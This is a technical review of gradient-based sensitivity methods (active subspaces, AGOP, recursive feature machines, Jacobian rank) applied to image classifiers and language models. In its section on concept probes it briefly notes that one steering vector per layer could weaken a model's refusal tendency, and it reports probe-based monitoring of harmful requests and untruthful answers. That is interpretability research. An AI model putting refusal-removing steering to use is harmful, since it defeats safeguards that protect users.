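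The subspace should also be stable. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* bootstraps the subspace and measures the distance from each resampled subspace to the original. That distance is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if some direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other. The paper reports the mean distance with a 99% interval, and cautions that such bootstrap intervals are biased when there are few gradients. Splitting the prompts in half and comparing the subspaces from each half is a stricter test, because the halves share no gradients. For ½‖x‖² with ten gradients in each half, the two subspaces would have little more in common than two random ones.

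One baseline is a random subspace of the same dimension: on average, n random directions out of m capture a share n/m of the eigenvalue total. For ½‖x‖², the ten best directions capture 10%, the same as ten random ones. The comparison has to use gradients from new prompts, because the top directions always beat random ones on the gradients that defined them. In a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, ten random directions capture only 0.4%, which is easy to beat. The leading principal components of the activations are a harder baseline, and beating them would show that the gradients add information beyond what the activations provide.

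The most direct test is to change one set of coordinates while holding the other fixed. The output should change with the kept coordinates y and barely change with the discarded coordinates z. The steps should be as large as the differences between real inputs, because C contains only slopes, which describe very small steps. For the discarded coordinates, a version of this test measures the quantity in the theorem exactly. For each y, we draw two independent values of z from the inputs that share this y and square the difference in f. The average of this square is twice E[(f − F)²], so half of it is the smallest mean squared error that any function of y could achieve, and we don't need to fit g. If the inputs are independent Gaussians with equal variance, we can take the second z from another random input. In a language model, this swap can produce a combination that no prompt would, so a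 large change in the output might reflect the strange input more than the importance of the discarded directions.

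## Experiments on image classifiers, small networks and single-concept probes

Active subspaces worked well on one version of the diffusion equation with 100 random inputs, where a function of a single coordinate predicted the output with an average error of 0.8%. A trained classifier has many more inputs and is not designed so that its output depends on a few combinations of them. Several experiments have still found that a few directions were enough for some purpose, such as shrinking a network or detecting a concept. These experiments took gradients of different functions, and only some of the results describe the network as a whole.

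### Replacing the later layers of an image classifier

In 2019, Cui and colleagues trained VGG-19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They cut the network after one of its layers and treated the activations there as the input vector. Their quantity of interest was the loss, which training reduces. Layer 4 has 8,192 neurons and layers 5 to 7 have 16,384 each, but only 105, 84, 54 and 36 leading directions, respectively, were needed to pass a threshold.

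Those counts are a little too low. The stated threshold is 95% of the eigenvalue total, but the formula for the computed counts uses square roots, so a share of 0.95², or about 90%, is enough. Other figures in the paper are consistent with the lower threshold. At layer 7, the first 50 directions leave out 6% of the total and the first 75 leave out 3%, so reaching 95% takes between 51 and 75 directions, which is still less than half a percent of the number of neurons.

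Cui and colleagues then replaced every layer after the cut with a simpler function, which projects the activations onto the 50 leading directions and computes each class score as a quadratic polynomial of the 50 coordinates. Before any retraining, accuracy on test images fell from the original 93.28% by 0.63 percentage points with the cut at layer 7 and by 4.40 points with the cut at layer 5. They then retrained the layers before the cut together with the new function, and in some versions also pushed many weights to zero.

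| Network | Test accuracy | Reduction in parameters | Reduction in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, original | 93.28% | | |
| Cut at layer 7, retrained | 93.38% | 7.80 times | 2.08 times |
| Cut at layer 5, retrained | 91.46% | 14.43 times | 3.44 times |
| Cut at layer 5, retrained with sparse weights | 90.40% | 23.98 times | 7.30 times |
| ResNet-110, original | 93.78% | | |
| Cut at layer 73, retrained | 90.48% | 2.06 times | 1.49 times |
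| Cut at layer 61, retrained with sparse weights | 89.26% | 3.19 times | 2.42 times |

The largest compression cut the number of parameters by a factor of 23.98 and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, though much of the compression came from the sparse weights. The later layers of VGG-19 also seem to do little on this task, since accuracy stayed fairly high when plain logistic regression replaced them. The active subspace with the polynomial did better than both logistic regression and the alternatives that used principal components. The accuracy before retraining is the best evidence of whether a few directions describe the original network, and it is good at layer 7.

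The results for ResNet-110 are more relevant to language models. Its eigenvalues fell off more slowly than the exponential decay seen in VGG-19, so 50 directions left out more of their sum. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best replacement reached 67.71% accuracy, against 71.94% for the original. Cui and colleagues suggest that skip connections are responsible. Each ResNet block adds its result to its input, so the block's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus another matrix, which is less likely to have low rank. Transformer layers add their results to the residual stream in the same way.

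Using the loss as the quantity of interest also limits what the subspace describes. The loss requires each image's true label, and its gradients weight the images very unevenly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, an image whose true class gets a probability of 0.99 has a squared gradient 2,500 times smaller than one whose true class gets 0.5. The leading directions therefore come mostly from images on which the network is unsure or wrong. Differentiating the class scores instead would better show what determines the network's answers in general.

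A sensitive direction also doesn't have to mean anything to a person. Cui and colleagues also computed leading directions with the pixels as inputs and combined them over several steps into a single pattern. Adding this pattern to CIFAR-10 test images changed the predicted class of 74.9% of them, while a random pattern of the same size changed 17.0%. In another data set, a picture of trousers still looked like trousers after they added such a pattern, but the network classified it as a T-shirt.

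### One direction per image

In *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, Ji, Ren and Law (2019) studied a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.86% accuracy. They added independent Gaussian noise to the 784 pixels of one image at a time and computed 667 gradients of the score for the predicted class. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, their example image had one active direction when the noise had a standard deviation of 20 or 30, and two when it was 50. They then used a quadratic function of one coordinate to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the score under noise of 20. For images on which the network was less than 90% sure, the estimates agreed well with those from 50,000 noisy copies of each image and took about a hundredth of the computation.

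This saving is useful, but it is weak evidence that the network has a simple structure. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and a linear function has exactly one active direction. The noise has a typical length of about 560 (20 times the square root of 784), but its component along any single direction is only about 20. The samples therefore seldom move far along the gradient, where curvature would matter most. Each image also has its own direction, and Ji and colleagues did not combine these directions.

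A theoretical result suggests that these directions should differ. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study "sparse" training sets, in which a classifier can fit each example independently of the others. They prove that, among classifiers whose Jacobian and constant offset are limited in size at each training example, the one with the lowest loss has a Jacobian of the form J = cxᵀ at each training example x. Every row is a multiple of x, so J has rank one and, to first order, only the component of an input change along x affects the output.

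Averaging JᵀJ over the training set gives C = E[‖c‖² xxᵀ]. In the theorem, c depends only on the class and length of x. If ‖c‖ is the same for every example, C is proportional to the average of xxᵀ, so its leading eigenvectors are the principal components of the inputs, computed without subtracting the mean. The gradients then add no information beyond the inputs. As with the function ½‖x‖², C can then have many equal eigenvalues even though the Jacobian has rank one at every example.

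In experiments by Walker and colleagues, real networks came closer to this ideal in some conditions than in others. Adding more altered copies of the images made a network trained on a subset of MNIST, the same digits that Ji and colleagues used, less aligned with its training examples. On CIFAR-10, networks with more capacity became more aligned.

### The weights of a trained layer

A sensitivity matrix describes how a layer's input affects the network's output. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that the layer's weights contain nearly the same matrix. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, a step v in the input becomes Wv, which has squared length vᵀWᵀWv, so WᵀW determines how much the layer stretches each direction. Their conjecture, the neural feature ansatz,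 is that in a trained network WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP for the layer's input. The layer would then amplify the directions that most affect the output.

They tested the conjecture on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, using fully connected networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They initialized the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW, both of which raise the correlation. In four tasks on photographs of faces, the correlation at the first layer was 0.97 or higher.

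The same work contains a good example of a description that someone could check. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs, and its accuracy was 90.79%. The diagonal of the AGOP was large at the pixels around the eyes. They then replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, which lowered the accuracy by only 3.66 points. Replacing the eyes instead lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The AGOP had led them to an unexpected prediction about the network, and the intervention confirmed it. (Because the relevant pixels lie close together in one part of the face, the diagonal was enough here and no one had to interpret an eigenvector.)

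In another test, they kept only the 2% of pixels with the largest diagonal entries and trained new networks on those pixels. Accuracy improved on several face-classification tasks. Few pixels were enough for these tasks, although the test used new networks rather than the one that had supplied the ranking.

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, add evidence from neural collapse. Late in training, the activations for all images of one class tend to converge to a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. In networks trained from small initial weights, most of the convergence within each class came from the part of the weights that WᵀW determines. Neural collapse may also help explain why so few directions are enough for image classifiers. Ten equally spaced points span only nine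 dimensions. A ten-class classifier can therefore reduce its last activations to nine numbers, but a language model that chooses among 256,000 tokens has no comparable limit.

### Recursive feature machines

If the AGOP shows which directions matter, it can also help a method that cannot learn them. Kernel regression, for example, normally uses a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues made the measure adjustable with a matrix M, so that the squared distance between x and z is (x − z)ᵀM(x − z). Their recursive feature machine works as follows.

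1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit kernel regression to the training data with the current M.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function over the training inputs.
4. Replace M with the AGOP (or a power of it, often the square root), and return to step 2.

After one round, two inputs count as nearly identical if they differ only in a direction that barely changes the function's output. The next round can therefore ignore that direction and use the data to fit the function along the others.

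On the 121 tabular tasks, this procedure averaged 85.37% accuracy, against 83.76% for the same kind of kernel without the updates, 81.96% for random forests and 79.37% for neural networks. Learning the directions thus added about 1.6 points. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, repeated the comparison on 120 of the data sets and found 85.10% with the updates and 83.71% without.

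Cheng and colleagues analyse each step exactly in the linear case. With unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the first update identifies the relevant subspace, and later updates only change the weights of the directions within it. They also show that the procedure converges to the solution of a regression with a penalty that favours low rank. A recursive feature machine may therefore find few directions partly because its algorithm is biased towards low rank. This bias is harmless for prediction, but it means that the number of directions cannot be treated as a property of the data alone.

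### When weights and gradients disagree

Radhakrishnan and colleagues could prove the ansatz only in restricted settings. One proof covers a single training example with initial weights of zero, another a single step of training, and the most general assumes very wide later layers with random weights. Boix-Adsera and colleagues, who include Mikhail Belkin, one of the researchers behind the original conjecture, derived an exact relation instead. It assumes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights whose strength is λ. When training has converged, the derivative of the total loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

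WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ,

where n is the number of training examples, hᵢ is the input to the layer for example i, and ∇ₕℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. The AGOP multiplies a gradient of the output by itself, whereas this formula multiplies a gradient of the loss by the activation.

For certain kernels, the two formulas are sums of the same terms with different weights. On a modular-arithmetic task, the two sets of weights were nearly proportional (R² = 0.987), which explains why the ansatz held there. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the exact formula generally correlated better with WᵀW than the AGOP did. However, the exact formula's correlation stays low for most of training and rises sharply only near the end, so the formula is of little use before then.

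They also built a case in which the ansatz fails almost completely. Each input has four numbers, and the target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. All but about one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). The target's gradient there is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so x₁ and x₂ dominate the AGOP. But x₃ and x₄ dominate the weights, because the coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times larger and the network still has to fit the rare inputs. After training, the cosine similarity between the AGOP and WᵀW was below 0.068, while the exact formula reached 0.994.

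In this example, the AGOP correctly identifies x₁ and x₂ as the inputs to which the output is most sensitive, on average, over that distribution. But a researcher who read it as a summary of what the network had learned would miss most of what the network had learned. Language models pose the same problem, because many of their abilities are rarely needed for ordinary text.

Depth creates a milder problem for the original claim that WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP. In a linear network with L layers, the first layer's WᵀW matches the AGOP raised to the power 1/L, so the claim holds only with the right exponent. Taking a power changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors, so their directions can match closely even when the number of directions that seem to matter differs.

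### Modular arithmetic

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, applied recursive feature machines to arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The task is to predict (a + b) mod 61 from a and b. Each input is a list of 122 numbers, all zeros except for a 1 among the first 61 that marks a and a 1 among the last 61 that marks b. The machine fits its training examples perfectly in every round. Its accuracy on new examples stays near zero for about the first eight rounds, then rises quickly to 100%.

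The AGOP changes well before the accuracy does. Its square root gradually takes on a block structure in which the off-diagonal blocks are circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place, in a direction that depends on the operation. Neural networks trained on the same tasks also learn weights with this structure, and the weights correlate highly with the networks' AGOPs. The gradients therefore showed progress that did not appear in the training loss or, at first, in the test loss. This is some of the better evidence that we can learn something about how a model solves a task from a sensitivity matrix.

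A short list of top eigenvectors would have missed it, however. Mallinar and colleagues stress that these features are not low-rank, and the form they report shows how far from it they are. The square root of the AGOP is

M = [A, Cᵀ; C, A], with A = aI + b11ᵀ,

where C here denotes a circulant block and not the sensitivity matrix, 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones, and a and b are constants. Set aside the two-dimensional space of vectors that are constant within each half of the input. On the other 120 dimensions, the eigenvalues of M come in pairs a + s and a − s, where s is a singular value of the circulant block. None of them can be negative, so s is at most a and no eigenvalue of M exceeds 2a. The eigenvalues of the AGOP are the squares of these. The largest is at most 4a², and each pair adds up to at least 2a², so the 60 pairs add up to at least 120a². Their stable rank is therefore at least 30.

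Yet only 63 numbers (one row of the circulant block and the two constants) determine all 14,884 entries of the matrix. The matrix is simple because its entries follow a pattern, not because it has few large eigenvalues. For multiplication and division, a researcher can see the pattern only after reordering the rows and columns by discrete logarithms, and so has to know what to look for.

Mallinar and colleagues also found that ordinary kernel machines learn the task easily if one first transforms the inputs with a random circulant matrix. So the particular directions with the largest eigenvalues can't matter much, as long as the matrix is circulant. Similarly, Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the AGOP with their exact formula on the same training examples. The two versions learned different circulant matrices, but both reached 100% accuracy.

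### Probes for a single concept

The most prominent use of these methods on language models has a much narrower aim. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), a team led by Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan located and influenced 512 concepts in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. The concepts fell into five classes, including fears, moods and locations. Finding one took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor. The results appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

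The researchers run the language model on prompts labeled by whether they involve the concept. They record the activations at one layer and train a probe, in this case a recursive feature machine, to predict the label from those activations. They use the top eigenvector of the probe's AGOP as the concept's vector at that layer, and repeat this for every layer. To monitor the model, they measure new activations along these vectors. To steer it, they add a multiple of each layer's vector to that layer's activations while the model writes.

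These are gradients of the probe, not of the language model's own output. The AGOP therefore shows which directions in the activations help to predict a label, and these can differ completely from the directions the later layers respond to. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, that the label depends on the first, and that the later layers depend only on the second. The probe's AGOP would point along the first coordinate, while the sensitivity matrix of the model from that layer onward would point along the second, so steering along the probe's vector would do nothing. The fact that steering often works is therefore a finding about the models, which the team considers surprising and unexplained.

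For monitoring, the team compared its probes with simpler ones on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B, all from 2024. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On the 70B model, the best single-layer AGOP probe scored 0.850 for harmful requests to AI agents, compared with 0.669 for linear regression and 0.731 for logistic regression. For toxic chat it scored 0.686, below linear regression's 0.734, and for untruthful answers it scored 0.909 against 0.907. Combining the probes from all layers removed most of the differences, with scores of 0.833 against 0.825 for harmful requests and 0.751 against 0.754 for toxic chat.

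Asking a language model directly worked much worse than using the probes on two of the three tasks. When the 70B model judged the same material, it scored 0.426 for harmful requests and 0.588 for toxic chat. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.127 and 0.544. For untruthful answers, the two models came close to the probes, with 0.892 and 0.899. The activations evidently contain information that the models' stated judgments lack, but an ordinary linear probe extracts most of it too, so the AGOP accounts for only a modest part of the probes' advantage.

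AGOP made more difference in steering. The team steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to translate Python programs into JavaScript and had GPT-4o rate the results. The AGOP vectors did best overall, while vectors from principal component analysis produced no valid translations. For translation into Chinese, German and Spanish, all the methods did about equally well. According to UC San Diego, newer and larger models were easier to steer, and the team could not test closed models such as Claude.

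### One direction or several

The steering results support the view that a single direction per layer is often enough to change a behaviour. For example, one vector per layer could weaken a model's tendency to refuse requests. Another vector, learned from product reviews and their star ratings, gradually moved the average rating that a model gave to 100 ordinary items from low to high, so a single coordinate could control a range of responses.

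More than one direction could carry the behaviour in these results. If vectors from five methods all steer a model into German about equally well, the model's output may respond similarly to many directions, and each method needs to find only one of them. Detecting toxic content also improved when the team combined probes from different layers, so no single layer's probe had captured all the available information. The team writes of "one or few directions" and notes exceptions to the rule that models represent concepts linearly. UC San Diego lists adapting the steering to specific inputs as a next step, which suggests that one fixed vector is not the best choice for every prompt.

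Steering is also only half of the direct test of an active subspace, because it changes the chosen coordinate but never holds that coordinate fixed while varying the others.

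## Measurements of language models one prompt at a time

The gradients of a concept probe describe only the probe, so a researcher who wants to describe the language model has to differentiate the model itself. The simplest way to start is with a single prompt. If the output is one number, any network gives a single direction, so the more informative studies use a vector as the output, usually the residual stream at the end of the network, and count the directions in its Jacobian. Some counts are very low, about seven out of 4,096 in one model and barely more than one in another. These low counts are the strongest evidence that language models depend on few directions, but their meaning depends on how each researcher built the matrix.

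### Multiplying the Jacobians of the layers

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to follow a small change in the residual stream to the end of the network. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers and 2,560 numbers. For each of 1,000 passages, they computed every layer's exact Jacobian at the last token's activation entering that layer. For every starting layer, they computed the effective rank of the product from its squared singular values.

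In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. The effective rank for the whole stack was 5.9 in Gemma and about 42 in OLMo.

Some decline is expected in any deep network because small differences compound across layers. If every layer stretched one direction 20% more than another, the first would be stretched about 340 times as much as the second after 32 layers. Effective rank is computed from the squares of these stretches, so the weaker direction would have about 1/117,000 of the stronger one's weight. A low effective rank for a whole stack of layers could therefore reflect depth more than anything the model has learned.

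This can be checked in OLMo because its developers published the random weights from which training began. With those weights, the network has the same architecture but has learned nothing. The effective rank of the whole stack was about 326 before training and 42 after, a reduction by a factor of about eight. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained figure as two orders of magnitude below initialization, but that is true only in comparison with the 4,006 they found for the untrained network's last layer alone.

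The true factor is probably larger, because none of these counts could exceed 512. To save computation, they kept only the 512 largest singular values at each step for Llama and for the products in OLMo. The 326 for untrained OLMo and the 436 for Llama's last layer are fairly close to that limit. There is good evidence that training causes the collapse in OLMo, although it comes from one training run. The other two models had no untrained version to compare.

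The few remaining directions don't form a single subspace that runs through the network. In Llama, the 64 leading output directions of a layer overlap with the 64 leading input directions of the next layer about as much as random subspaces would, so a description based on these directions would need a different set for every layer.

### Averaged Jacobians and isolated tokens

Fernando and Guitchounts probably calculated these numbers from averaged Jacobians rather than from Jacobians at one prompt. They computed 1,000 Jacobians for each layer and also their average, but they don't specify which they multiplied to get the product. Their later experiment, in which they edit the Jacobians, explicitly uses averages, and its unedited products have effective ranks of 7.12 in Llama, 55.5 in OLMo and 5.92 in Gemma, close to the main figures of 6.7, 42 and 5.9. They also report each main figure as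 a single number, with no spread across passages.

A product of averaged Jacobians is not the Jacobian of the model at any prompt, and its rank can be higher or lower than the rank at a single prompt. Suppose a layer has the Jacobian diag(1, 1) on half the prompts and diag(1, −1) on the other half. Both matrices have rank two, but their average is diag(1, 0), which has rank one. If the two matrices are instead diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), each has rank one, but their average has rank two. So we can't infer from the 6.7 how many directions matter at a particular prompt.

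They also passed each activation through an isolated copy of the layer, as if the token were the only one in the prompt and could attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1. In a real prompt, the last token divides its attention among itself and all the earlier tokens, and changing it alters those weights. The isolated Jacobian gives full weight to the token's effect on itself and leaves out the change in attention. Even with each passage's own Jacobians, the product would therefore omit interactions between tokens, although it would be evaluated at activations that those interactions helped produce.

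### Removing the non-normal part

A matrix is *normal* if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, in which case its singular values are the sizes of its eigenvalues. A matrix that is not normal can stretch some directions by far more than the size of its largest eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so its effective rank is about 1.001. Replacing the 10 with 0 leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and raises the effective rank to 2.

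Fernando and Guitchounts scaled the non-normal part of every layer's Jacobian. The Schur decomposition writes a Jacobian as Q(Λ + N)Q*, where Q is a set of perpendicular axes, Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N, the non-normal part, has entries only above the diagonal. They multiplied N by a factor c, kept Λ and Q fixed, and recomputed the product of all the layers' Jacobians. They also ran two controls at c = 1, one that replaced N with a random matrix with the same sum of squared entries, and one that kept N but gave each layer random axes.

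| Effective rank of the whole stack | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-normal part removed (c = 0) | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| As trained (c = 1) | 7.12 | 55.5 | 5.92 |
| Non-normal part doubled (c = 2) | 2.53 | 12.4 | 1.60 |
| Random matrix in place of N | 215.9 | 349.4 | |
| Random axes | 16.5 | 305.3 | |

The random matrices were as large as the trained ones and went through the same number of multiplications, but their count stayed in the hundreds. Depth and size alone therefore do not explain a count of seven. In Llama, the triangular shape of N accounts for most of the collapse, since random axes raise the count only to 16.5. In OLMo, the collapse also depends on the trained axes. In the untrained OLMo, changing c made almost no difference.

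The paper's conclusion that taking out the non-normal part largely removes the bottleneck is fair for OLMo, where the number of directions returns almost to its untrained level. But in Llama the number is still only 45 out of 4,096, or about 1%, and in Gemma it is 39 out of 2,560. Much of the concentration in those two models must come from their eigenvalues and axes. The experiment also edits a product of matrices rather than a working model, so it cannot show that the model's predictions depend on the part removed.

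### How many features can a forward pass carry?

The Jacobian doesn't support Fernando and Guitchounts's further conclusion that the bottleneck limits how many independent features a single forward pass can carry from the embedding to the logits. For Llama, that limit would be about seven. But a Jacobian describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, not how much of the input the output reflects.

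A function can preserve many features even when its Jacobian has an effective rank of about 1. Suppose a function has 101 inputs, each equal to +1 or −1. Its first hundred outputs are tanh(10xᵢ), and its last output is x₁₀₁. Every output is almost exactly equal to its input, so the function preserves all 101 features. But tanh is nearly flat at 10 and −10, so the slopes of the first hundred outputs are below one ten-millionth, while the slope of the last is 1. The effective rank of the Jacobian is therefore 1 to many decimal places. Language models contain components that saturate in a similar way. When an attention weight is close to 1, small changes in the underlying scores barely change it, even though the choice of which token to attend to may determine the answer.

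Effective rank also gives almost no weight to directions that respond weakly. A feature with a small singular value is faint, but later computation can amplify it if there is little noise. A few numbers can also encode many features. For example, one number with 1,024 distinguishable levels can encode ten yes-or-no features. An algorithm can reconstruct the exact text of a prompt from a language model's hidden activations, which would be unlikely if they could encode only seven features.

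The product leaves out parts of the route from embedding to logits: everything that reaches the last position from earlier tokens, the final normalisation, and the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The normalisation removes changes in the length of the residual stream, so a direction that mostly lengthens the final vector could dominate the product but hardly affect the prediction.

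A narrower version of the claim is correct, which is that if the Jacobian at a prompt has exact rank r, tiny changes to the input can move the output in at most r independent directions, to first order. For the numbers above, even this limit applies only to the product of averaged, isolated layers.

### Freezing the network at one prompt

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), Golden builds a matrix that reproduces a model's output for one prompt. Most parts of a transformer multiply their input by something that itself depends on the input. If we run the model on a prompt and then hold these multipliers at the values they took, only linear operations remain. Golden holds them fixed in three kinds of component.

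1. **Normalisation** divides a vector x by a measure of its size, √var(x). Golden keeps the value of this divisor from the actual run and treats it as a constant, so the step becomes multiplication by a fixed number.
2. **Activation functions** such as Swish have the form x · sigmoid(x). He fixes the sigmoid factor and leaves the x in front of it free. In Llama's version, SwiGLU, one linear function of the input multiplies the Swish of another, and he fixes the Swish. GELU, which Gemma uses, also has a free x multiplied by a factor that he can fix.
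3. **Attention** takes a weighted average of value vectors, which are linear functions of the residual stream. The weights come from a softmax, and he fixes those.

The models Golden studied have no constant offsets in their linear layers, so freezing the chosen factors makes the whole network linear in the embeddings. He freezes them by having the differentiation software treat them as constants, or "detach" them, so he calls the resulting matrix the *detached Jacobian*. Each token in the prompt has its own matrix. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the vector the model uses to predict the next token.

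The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. In a revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), it was below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, so the remaining error is just rounding.

This accuracy confirms that the code is correct, but it is not a discovery about language models. The freezing never changes the output at the prompt itself, so the reconstruction would be equally exact for random weights. Other matrices can also reproduce the output exactly. For any input x and output y, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y. Any finding would have to be in the structure of Golden's particular matrices.

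### Why it is not the ordinary Jacobian

A single Swish unit shows how the two matrices differ. At x = 1, the sigmoid is 0.731, so the output is 0.731. The frozen slope is also 0.731, and multiplying it by the input gives the output exactly. The ordinary derivative includes the change in the sigmoid, so multiplying it by the input gives 0.928 instead of 0.731.

When x rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094. The ordinary derivative predicts a rise of 0.093, while the frozen slope predicts 0.073. So the ordinary Jacobian predicts the effect of a small change, while the detached Jacobian reproduces the output at the point where it was computed.

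The detached and ordinary Jacobians can also differ in rank. For example, a normalisation that divides a vector by its length has a detached Jacobian at (3, 4) equal to the identity divided by 5, which has rank two. Its ordinary Jacobian there has rank one, because stretching the input does not change the output. The sensitivity matrix and the active subspace use ordinary derivatives, so a low rank in a detached Jacobian is not direct evidence of a small active subspace.

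The two agree in a ReLU network without constant offsets, where each unit is either on or off and the ordinary Jacobian times the input gives the output. The same matrix applies throughout a region around the input. Golden's method extends work on image denoisers with this property. In a transformer, the factors that the method freezes vary smoothly, so no such region exists. The later paper therefore describes the mapping as "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear.

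This distinction affects how much the studies support each other. Fernando and Guitchounts cite the low rank of detached Jacobians as strong evidence that the collapse they measured is real. The results agree, but one study averages sensitivities for isolated tokens, the other decomposes the value of a single output, and they count dimensions differently. Multiplying many matrices could also concentrate both results in a few directions.

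### The bridge out of Marin

The detached matrices do have very few dominant directions. Across 100 short phrases, such as "To see" and "The old man", Golden found an average stable rank for the first token's matrix of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. These values mean that the leading direction holds roughly 94% and 99% of the sum of squared singular values. (The first token in Llama is a marker for the beginning of the text, while in Qwen it is the first piece of the phrase itself.)

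Each singular direction has an input vector and an output vector. Golden compared the input vectors with the embeddings of known tokens and converted the output vectors into tokens the way the model converts its final vector. His main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.1 8B continues with "Golden". Marin County is at the northern end of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Golden also computed the matrices up to each intermediate layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output vectors of early layers decode to nonsense. Those of the middle layers decode to words such as "bridge" and "exit", then to "toll" and San Francisco Bay place names such as Oakland and Berkeley, and eventually to "Golden". Qwen 3 14B predicts "only", and its vectors decode to words such as "highway", "coast" and "span". The input-side vectors of Llama 3.2 3B decode to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is",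 and to other words with no clear relation to the prompt.

Some of this is close to guaranteed. If nearly all of a matrix's output lies along one direction, and that matrix supplies most of the final vector, the direction must be close to the final vector, which by definition decodes to likely next tokens. The smaller directions are more informative because they don't have to decode to place names. They are also less tidy. In Qwen 3 14B, the third vectors in several late layers decode to lists that include "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Elvis". Readers can easily pick out the relevant words from such lists, so a fair test would ask someone to match lists to prompts without knowing which belonged together.

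Golden tried one intervention. He computed the matrix at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B placed the bridge in the Grand Canyon. He calls the results a pilot and shows one prompt per model. He takes them as validation that the matrix captures semantic content, and for these examples it seems to. But a matrix close to rank one maps almost any input to nearly the same direction, so applying it may amount to adding a fixed steering vector. The intervention carries a concept over from the first prompt and does not describe how the model would have handled the second.

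In an online comment, Golden argues that the detached Jacobian captures how a network computes a representation, whereas methods such as the Jacobian lens find the representations themselves. This is only partly true. The matrix describes exactly how the embeddings combine once the attention weights and other factors have their values, but freezing those values leaves out how the network computed them. If attention to "Marin" leads the model to "Golden", the matrix includes that attention as a constant and doesn't show what caused it.

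### Ordinary Jacobians with the whole prompt in place

Two other studies keep the ordinary Jacobian, leave the rest of the prompt in place, and check their predictions against the full model. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, wanted to know which tokens in a prompt most affect the prediction. They measured the change in the model's probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a small change δ to the embedding of token t, the divergence is approximately

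½ δᵀJₜᵀFJₜδ,

where Jₜ is the Jacobian from that embedding to the final vector, and F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W. Here W is the matrix that produces the logits and p is the vector of probabilities. JₜᵀFJₜ is thus a sensitivity matrix for one prompt, with the outputs weighted by their effect on the probabilities.

Liu and colleagues keep only the leading eigenvector of F, the direction in which changing the final vector most affects the probabilities. A single backward pass then gives a score for every token. They report that dropping the other eigenvectors makes the scores only slightly worse. They tested this method and a related one for the model's confidence by ablating tokens, using two data sets and six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The two methods significantly outperformed established gradient-based methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and data set.

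That is good evidence that one output direction is often enough to rank the tokens of a prompt, and the ablations are large changes. But the softmax may explain much of this result. If only k next tokens have any real probability, diag(p) − ppᵀ has rank at most k − 1 for any network, so with two candidates it has rank one. A confident model will therefore have few important output directions at each prompt, and they will change when the candidates change.

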